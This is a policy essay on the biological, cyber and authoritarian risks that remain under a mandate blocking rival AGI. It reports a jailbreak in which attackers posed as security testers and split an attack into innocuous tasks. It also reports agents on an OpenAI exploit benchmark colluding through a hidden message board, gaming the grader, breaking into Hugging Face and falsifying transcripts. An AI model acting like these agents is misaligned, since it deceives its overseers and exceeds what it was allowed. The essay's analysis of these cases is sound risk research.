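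Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also stayed below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the model's system card on an exercise about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model, yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

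Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it, and doubts that this method will warn of a sudden jump. The outside reviewers at MCNAIR also note that the judgement on Mythos 5.1 depends mostly on exercises with human participants. These are better evidence than multiple-choice tests, but they are slow, small and hard to turn into a fixed threshold. An enforcement body that wanted to set its ceiling by biological danger instead of FLOP would have the same difficulty.

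A blocking mandate would probably reduce the risk of biological weapons somewhat. If it stopped research on general AI as well as large training runs, it would hold chat models near their present level, short of the point where they could replace the rarest experts. With only a cap on computation, they would still reach that point, but later.

### Biological design tools

The clearest demonstration of what a specialised tool can do involved a virus that is harmless to people. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used models trained on genomes, roughly as a chat model is trained on text, to write complete genomes with the well-studied bacteriophage ΦX174 as a template. They tested the designs in the laboratory, and sixteen produced working viruses, which varied in how well they grew. One used a DNA-packaging protein from a distant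 evolutionary relative. No one had previously designed a complete bacteriophage genome this way.

AI's contribution is harder to judge. A review of an earlier version on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on papers before journals publish them, praised the laboratory work but criticized the team for not comparing its models with simpler methods. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how many working viruses a simpler way of varying ΦX174 would have produced. ΦX174 is also tiny and well known, and the team had the expertise to build and test the models' designs. The result does not show that the same tools could be used to design a virus that infects people, which would be a different problem.

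MIRI's draft treaty leaves applied research legal, and a genome model is applied work almost by definition. Doctors have good reason to want these models, since designed bacteriophages might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The models would therefore keep improving throughout the halt, and an inspector who approved one could be applying the treaty correctly.

General models are also beginning to do some of this work themselves. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The task was to predict how RNA sequences would perform and to design better ones, and the model matched the best of the participants. A freeze on general AI would leave existing models with that ability, and people could keep using them alongside newer specialised tools.

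### Screening DNA orders

Anyone who designs a new sequence on a computer has to turn it into physical DNA, and most laboratories order that DNA from a company. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with a list of dangerous genes and proteins. This screening is one of the few points where a third party can stop an attack before any laboratory work begins.

AI design tools can weaken the screening of DNA orders, because a protein may keep its function after much of its sequence has changed. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to rewrite proteins of concern and ran the results through companies' screening software, which missed thousands of variants. The team worked with four DNA-synthesis companies on corrections before publishing. According to the trade publication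 GlobalSpec, the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The team tested the variants only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed ones would have worked.

The episode gives some support to both sides. Defenders found the weakness first and largely repaired it within the existing system. But the software still starts from known threats, and one outside expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting dangerous proteins that do not exist yet remains a significant challenge. The chat models tested so far are less impressive at evading screening. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA fragments that would pass screening and still assemble into a virus, and the model met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. The company doubts that the scores are strong evidence of whether the model would succeed or fail in practice.

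### How likely an epidemic is

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if chat models acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Models have probably met the virology condition already, given how far they now outscore individual experts.

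In its own summary of the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert's estimate fell back to about 0.4% assuming compulsory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on the models. So the experts thought these ordinary precautions could remove most of the added danger, but a blocking mandate requires neither.

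Forecasters in the later survey by Parry and colleagues, which also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion, disagreed widely. Their median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. After they learned how little AI had helped the novices, the median fell to 0.2%. They said it would be 0.7% if, in a future trial, 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The definition of "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, so part of the baseline would remain even if no attacker ever used AI.

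An epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the surveys' threshold, is far short of an existential catastrophe. Covid-19 killed millions and did not come close to ending civilisation. The surveys do not estimate how often a human-caused epidemic would be thousands of times worse than their threshold. An epidemic that severe would probably require something unlike any natural disease, such as a pathogen with a combination of traits that evolution has not produced, or a mirror organism built from mirror-image molecules. Novices using chatbots to make known agents may account for most of the yearly risk in the surveys, while experts using design tools to make new agents contribute more of the danger to humanity as a whole. A ceiling on general AI does least to prevent experts from making new agents.

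### Tacit skill and the rare success

Sceptics can point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attack killed nobody. Much laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Hong's trial is the best direct evidence that a chatbot does not replace this skill, at least for beginners using models from 2025. Even if AI improved their reading and planning, most amateurs would presumably still fail in the laboratory.

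People who worry more reply that averages are the wrong measure, because one successful attack is enough. Nine of Hong's 153 beginners completed the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without AI, so the need for tacit skill does not stop every beginner. An attacker may also be a trained biologist. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Such a person is not most likely to fail at the production stage, and a tool that helps with design could matter more than Hong's result suggests.

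The two sides largely disagree about who would attack and how fast the tools will improve. On present evidence the sceptics are mostly right about novices, though the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' chances. They have much less evidence about experts, because nobody has run a comparable trial with people who already have the skills. Automated laboratories could also lower the physical barrier by letting software do work that used to require trained people. A mandate that left robotics and applied biology legal would not slow this automation. Even a small yearly risk adds up if the mandate lasts for decades.

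### Who is responsible for prevention

Much of the protection against misuse of chat models currently comes from companies' own rules. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one case, in which Claude was asked to help with a grant application for research that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to spread more easily and escape immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (Slashdot, 2026) notes that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, so the case is not evidence that anyone was building a weapon. Legitimate research is hard to tell apart from weapons work because some scientists pursue such research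 openly with public money.

Strict filters also get in the way of ordinary science. In August, Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Blocks on virology and toxicology stayed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public Fable 5.2 keeps strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser ones. These arrangements are sensible, but a company can change them at any time, and they do not work for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

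The physician Céline Gounder points out that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily, and she finds gaps in American rules on AI safety, DNA screening and risky research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act do require developers of the most advanced models to assess and manage severe risks, and nearly every country makes it a crime to prepare a biological attack. But criminal law does little to deter someone who is willing to die, and it usually depends on the police discovering the plot in time.

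The main international law on biological weapons is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons and requires them to prevent such work on their territory. It has no inspectors and no routine way to check whether states comply. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for well over a decade. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto action.

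Verification is harder for biology than for AI training. MIRI's inspectors would count chips and FLOP, which are scarce, expensive and easy to tie to a forbidden activity. A laboratory that makes vaccines uses much the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and a small sample of a germ can grow into a large one. The AI inspectors would have neither the expertise nor the authority to inspect such a laboratory. A government could therefore comply fully with the blocking mandate and still use legal AI to run a weapons programme, without giving the inspectors reason to object.

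## Cyberattacks with permitted AI

A cyberattack takes place almost entirely in software, so the attacker avoids the laboratory work that defeats most would-be makers of biological weapons. Some existing AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions, can already carry out much of an attack themselves. A mandate that only stops people from building stronger models would leave these in use. But software is much easier to repair than a human body. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and one fix can protect every copy of a program.

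### How AI changes attack and defence

Many break-ins depend on a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend. The attacker has to find one and write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Once inside, the attacker may spend days looking for passwords and moving from one machine to the next. Defenders look for the same mistakes, but then have to write a patch, which corrects the program, and wait for people to install it.

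AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. Exploits mostly help attackers, though defenders also write them to check that a suspected flaw is real. AI may change the work after a break-in the most. Skilled hackers are scarce, so a small group could once handle only a few targets at a time, but with AI agents it can run as many intrusions as it can pay for. Patching speeds up the least because, although a model can draft a fix quickly, people still have to check that it breaks nothing else, and the owner of each machine has to install it.

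A machine is exposed from the day attackers have an exploit for a flaw until the day its owner installs the patch. An owner who installs the patch 30 days after a flaw becomes public is exposed for nine days if the exploit takes three weeks to write. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). At that speed, the same owner is exposed for nearly all 30 days.

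### Attacks and tests up to late 2026

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence it describes, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw and prepare an exploit, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the attack.

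The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as security firm employees running defensive tests. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source programs, so AI mainly contributed labour. Claude was unreliable, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so people had to check its claims. Anthropic does not name the victims, so outsiders can't easily check its 80–90% figure.

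Models have become much more capable since then. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises, while no model could complete any at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested models on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

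*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. These networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show a danger to small, badly defended organisations, but are weaker evidence of a danger to well-defended ones. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the largest computing budget it tested, so an attacker with more money could get further with the same model, even under a ceiling on training.

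Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but organisations were also spending far more to find them. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If so, part of this ability is already in models that anyone can download.

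Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release when it announced the model in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The company gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to the model, with up to $100 million of free use, so they could fix flaws before other developers had similar models.

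The restriction soon loosened. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public, with filters. In October it set up three tiers of access for vetted security professionals (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), while filters on the public models blocked most cyber work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the filters on the public Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, though Anthropic says they are as strong as before. Anthropic may well have made the filters more accurate, but it decides for itself how strict they are, as it does with its biology filters.

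### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which asks a model to write exploits for 898 real software flaws. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw allows no exploit. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198.

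OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they shared an internal service for installing software, and some found they could use it to leave messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

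Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. Their reasoning shows that they expected the grading program to check their method too, so they looked for ways to deceive it. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the grading program worked.

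The agents got in using previously unknown flaws and login details left exposed on the internet. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. At least one agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's grader did not check the method and would have accepted the flags the agents already had.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had identified the model responsible. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A team at OpenAI had seen activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant.

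The agents caused this harm without an attacker's instructions, so punishing or deterring attackers would not have prevented it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

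A mandate against rival AGI would not address this problem either. An internal model led the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The internal model was similar in scale to Sol, which is far from superintelligence. A ceiling like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would forbid companies from training another model of that size, but OpenAI could keep running the ones it has, and the ceiling includes no rule about how to isolate or monitor agents. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, and a ceiling on the training of each model does not limit how many copies someone runs at once.

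The investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the evidence. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. An inspector judging an agent's actions from its own log would face the same difficulty.

### Whether defenders catch up

The Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities expects defence to dominate in the long run, but says "the transitional period will be fraught", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*. The long-run forecast is plausible because developers can search their own code before releasing it and fix a flaw once for all their users. In an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview,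 more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model.

Programs that people check often may also have few flaws left that AI can find. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used code library that other AI tools had already searched. Curl's lead maintainer took this as a sign that Mythos was no better than those tools. The result is encouraging for defenders either way, since the earlier searches had left a stronger model little to find.

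Repairs are much slower than discovery. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the low number of patches, calling the data "fishy" and objecting that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic attributed the low number partly to maintainers still being early in the 90 days they normally have before a flaw becomes public.

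That explanation accounts for less as time passes. On 2 November, Anthropic's public count (2026) listed 5,087 disclosed flaws in 680 open-source projects, of which 629 (about 12%) were known to be patched, compared with 14% of the serious flaws in May. The November count includes less serious flaws, many of the reports may be recent, and Anthropic misses some patches, but a large backlog remains. Companies that repair their own code do better. Anthropic says its customers used an older public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

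Old infrastructure is even harder to patch. The maker of an industrial controller or a cheap router may have gone out of business, and a factory may run the same machine for decades because stopping it for an update is expensive. Patches also don't fix exposed passwords, which were part of how Hugging Face was breached.

A blocking mandate could help defenders. The number of unrepaired flaws that the available AI can find rises as new code introduces flaws and as better AI brings older ones within reach, and it falls as flaws are repaired. While models keep improving, the supply of older flaws within reach may keep growing quickly. If a mandate froze general capability, that growth would fall close to zero, and the total would shrink whenever defenders repaired flaws faster than new code added them. This is probably the best argument that the mandate reduces cyber risk, but it depends on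 a ban on algorithm research as well as a cap on computation, and it doesn't apply to equipment that nobody repairs.

Filters on AI models can also block defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that making safeguards both strong and precise enough is a major challenge, since cyber skills have helpful and destructive uses. Withdrawing open models would take a tool away from attackers, but it would also have taken away the model Hugging Face used to investigate the attack.

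Well-funded organisations that update their software often will probably end up safer, but those that depend on volunteers or old equipment will probably be more exposed for years, even if AI never improves again.

### Which cyberattacks could be catastrophic

Most cyberattacks cost money, and the victims recover. Hugging Face, for example, recovered from its break-in by rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year, but warns that the total is hard to estimate. That is under half of one percent of world output. Civilisation would survive ten times that cost, though the burden would be comparable to a bad recession every year.

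A long power failure is more dangerous because water, food and hospitals depend on electricity. In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and operators restored power within hours, largely by working the equipment by hand. To kill millions, an attack would probably have to black out much of a continent for months. The attacker would have to physically destroy equipment such as large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. Grids differ in their equipment, so an attacker has to tailor the attack to each one, but AI agents can do much of that work. The Cooling Tower result suggests they are making progress, though it came from a simulation without defenders. A grid attack could cause mass death in one country, but it is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

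Attacks on nuclear command could do far more damage. An intruder might create a false warning or cut leaders off from their forces. During a crisis, when leaders may already have reasons to strike first, even a small intrusion of this kind could start a war that kills a large part of humanity. An intruder is unlikely to launch a missile directly, because states try to isolate these systems and require people to authorise a launch. Outsiders know too little about the systems' defences to usefully quantify the risk.

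### Theft or sabotage of the permitted system

Stealing the permitted system's weights would defeat the mandate. The thief would have an AI above the ceiling without having trained one, so inspectors looking for large training runs would find nothing. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. A mandate that forbids only building a rival would not cover the theft, so it would need to forbid possession as well.

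Sabotage is as serious as theft where the permitted system enforces the ban. An attacker who disabled the system would suspend enforcement, and one who altered it unnoticed might be able to direct it. Insiders could also try to seize it without needing to break in. Theft and sabotage of the permitted system are therefore the only cyberattacks that enforcers have reason to police even under a narrow mandate. Under a treaty without a permitted system, there would be less to steal, but inspectors would still need to protect their monitoring equipment and records.

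The events of July suggest that this protection will be difficult. OpenAI is one of the world's leading AI companies, yet its own agents gained administrator access to a research cluster before it stopped them. The cluster supported virtual machines for agents rather than holding model weights, but OpenAI still tightened its controls on access to weights afterwards.

Guarding the permitted system could make other computers safer. The system would probably run on some of the same software as banks and hospitals, so they would also benefit if the enforcer reported the flaws it found. But an enforcer that sabotages rival projects needs access to their computers, and it loses that access once someone patches the flaw it uses. Intelligence agencies already face this choice. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for years. After the agency's exploit leaked in 2017, the WannaCry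 attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. An enforcer responsible only for blocking AGI, and not for protecting hospitals, would have even more reason to keep such flaws secret.

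## Authoritarian rule with permitted AI

Governments can do great harm by using legal AI to control their own people, without the permitted system or a forbidden training run. Many states already use facial recognition and automated censorship, and a mandate that only blocks rival AGI does not restrict either.

### Why rulers depend on other people

Rulers need soldiers and police to carry out orders, officials to run the state, and workers to produce the wealth it taxes. Any of these groups can refuse. In August 2024, after weeks of deadly violence against protesters in Bangladesh, the army's leaders decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister, fled the country the next day. Freedom House, which rates political freedom around the world, has since recorded two years in a row in which internet freedom improved more in Bangladesh than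 in any other country it covers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state's dependence on its citizens may do more than elections to make it serve them. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less. They can manage without much taxation and use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

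AI could give other states the same independence, but some of the steps need much more advanced AI than others.

| What rulers have needed people for | What AI can do instead | AI required |
|---|---|---|
| Watching opponents | Recognise faces, read messages, track movements | Existing AI |
| Censorship | Find and delete banned material | Existing AI, with people for difficult cases |
| Propaganda | Write and spread it in bulk | Existing AI, though its power to change minds is less certain |
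| Force | Guide drones and armed robots | Existing AI for some tasks; much better robots to replace most soldiers and police |
| Administration | Draft rules, decide cases | Existing AI for routine work; AI near the ceiling for most of the rest |
| Labour and taxes | Do most of the work in the economy | AI near or above a high ceiling |

The ratings in the last column are rough, and force is the hardest to judge. Steering a vehicle and recognising a target are narrow skills. MIRI's draft treaty expressly allows work on specific applications such as self-driving cars, so some of the technology behind armed robots would keep improving. A ruler also wouldn't have to replace every soldier, because a small loyal force with enough machines might do what a large conscript army would refuse to do. No government has tried this, so the argument is theoretical.

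### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government keep control comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). *AI-tocracy* compares 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with facial-recognition purchases by local police and other security agencies, identified among about three million government contracts.

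Local unrest led police to buy more of the technology. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. It is harder to establish whether the purchases then reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make the technology appear to cause protests.

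Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. From weather records and reports of unrest elsewhere in China, they predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have. They tested whether the prediction held equally well where police had a lot of AI. In their basic estimate, the effect of protest-friendly weather was 0.918 − 0.227A, where A is the prefecture's stock of police AI in standard deviations above the average. One standard deviation more AI than average therefore cut the effect by about a quarter. Where police had also bought cameras, the cut was more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, which suggests the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments.

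The main estimate is imprecise, and two of its four versions are significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The study also measures police purchases, not how police used them. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Still, the result is stronger evidence than an anecdote, and it concerns software much weaker than what police can buy now.

The police also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards a force with fewer officers on the street who could refuse an order.

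A blocking mandate would do little to slow facial recognition, because it is a narrow application rather than general AI. Facial recognition companies that won a security contract after local unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, for private customers as well as the state. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. This cycle of repression and product development could continue under the mandate.

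### Language models and newer surveillance

Authoritarian governments that use AI to recognise faces can also use chat models to control what people say. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examined Chinese procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, and tested how Chinese models respond to 200 politically sensitive images. It found AI in policing, courts and prisons, and reports that Beijing is pushing courts to use AI to recommend judgements and sentences. AI now does much of the country's online censorship, and companies such as Tencent and Baidu sell censorship tools to smaller firms.

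Censorship still needs human reviewers. In more than 100 job advertisements, companies sought them for the cultural and political judgement that software lacked. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce this need. A freeze on general AI might therefore keep in place a few reviewers who can refuse to censor, although the models of late 2026 may already have replaced some of them.

A freeze would do less to protect minorities. Most commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly to monitor what people write in those languages, and the market is too small for companies to improve them. The Chinese state is paying for models that can do this monitoring. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a government could probably adapt an existing open model for this purpose without exceeding the limit on post-training.

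Elected governments use such tools too. Police in Delhi, India, have used facial recognition and camera-equipped smart glasses at protests (Kava and Karunakaran, *Explained*). India has no dedicated law on facial recognition, and a petition before the Delhi High Court challenges the surveillance of one protest site. *In Modi’s India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes the national government using AI and surveillance against waves of student protests. *The global net* (Anna, 2026), a newsletter on surveillance, relays a report that Indian police identified and arrested people on their way to protests. These accounts show that police use the technology, but none measures how many people it deters from protesting.

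Persuasion is harder to assess. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* reports that internet freedom fell worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row, with conditions worsening in 27 countries and improving in 17. Of the report's 21 indicators, the one for manipulation of online information by governments and other powerful groups has declined most steadily. The methods include AI-generated content, paid commenters, and imitation news sites. The decline began long before chat models existed, so AI cannot be the main cause of most of it. AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, but this does not establish whether people believe more of it.

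### Prediction errors

Some political scientists think better engineering will not remove one of the technology's limits. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold. If it is low, police punish many harmless people and provoke anger, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. Citizens also adapt by wearing masks or using coded language, and local officials manipulate the figures they send to the capital.

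Suppose a city of 10 million contains 1,000 people who would organise a revolt, and software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged are organisers. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.01%, it would flag the same 900 organisers but only about 1,000 others. The trade-off would remain, but a ruler might find it tolerable.

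Language models could help in the first case too. No police force has enough officers to read the messages of 100,000 suspects, but existing models could read them first and give officers a shorter list. A regime that doesn't mind hurting innocent people can accept many errors, at least until those errors provoke mass protests.

People under heavy surveillance can still protest and get a government to change its policy. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the end of China's "zero covid" policy. In November 2022 people across the country, whose population is among the most closely watched in the world, protested against lockdowns. Some held up blank sheets of paper so that there was no forbidden text to punish. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the policy, though economic strain also contributed to the change. Today's AI makes resistance harder and more dangerous, but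 not impossible.

### Gradual disempowerment

Surveillance helps a ruler who wants more power, but Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slower way people could lose influence without anyone planning it. American workers receive about 60% of national income as pay, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers, companies that keep employing people will lose to those that don't, and wages will stop being the main way households get money.

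A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate people or listen to them. Elections may continue, but officials rely on AI to draft the laws and explain what they mean. Obvious remedies can make matters worse. For example, if the government supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say. In the extreme outcome, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, and Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could die out.

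A blocking mandate helps more here than with surveillance, because the full process requires AI that can replace people in almost every role, which is close to the definition of AGI. A low ceiling and a working ban on algorithm research would prevent it while they lasted. A high ceiling might not, since slightly subhuman robots like those in Tegmark's Gatekeeper scenario could displace most workers.

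People could also lose some influence earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chat models, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI. Such teams might win because they are more efficient, even if what they produce no longer reflects the values of the people in them. They don't need AI more capable than today's ceiling allows.

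*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply posted online, disputes that everyone would lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, those owners receive the income from AI, and the people who run states and AI companies have strong reasons to stay in charge. The likely result is a small, very powerful elite. The reply rates the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This seems right, but everyone outside the elite would still lose power. The reply also accepts that states may stop caring about citizens whose work they don't need.

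It also argues that a slow danger leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that in *Gradual Disempowerment* every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Past technologies met strikes, political movements and regulation, and Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI too, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, likewise replies that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

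These replies are persuasive about democracies in the early stages, when workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. They are weaker later on, because the process removes the means of resistance, and they offer little to people who have no real vote now. Timing therefore matters. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, and argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates the comparison with oil states by saying that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Many Saudi citizens live well but have almost no say in government. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. A mandate that delays AGI gives other countries time to build similar institutions, but doesn't require them to.

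### Powers created by enforcement

Enforcing a mandate can also add to the danger. Under MIRI's draft, intelligence agencies and police search for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. Governments also track and interview people who could do forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

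They accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. The draft prevents this. To limit abuse by governments, they suggest multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research.

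The comparison with a race is fair, though it matters most to people who expect alignment to succeed. MIRI expects alignment to fail, in which case the race would end with nobody in control. The comparison also doesn't show how dangerous the halt itself would be, so the proposed safeguards need to be examined separately.

Multilateral control protects states from one another better than it protects citizens from their own state. Chinese inspectors in America would want to know whether Americans were secretly training AI. They would have no particular reason to object if the FBI questioned a scientist too harshly, and might even find it reassuring. American inspectors in China would be in the same position.

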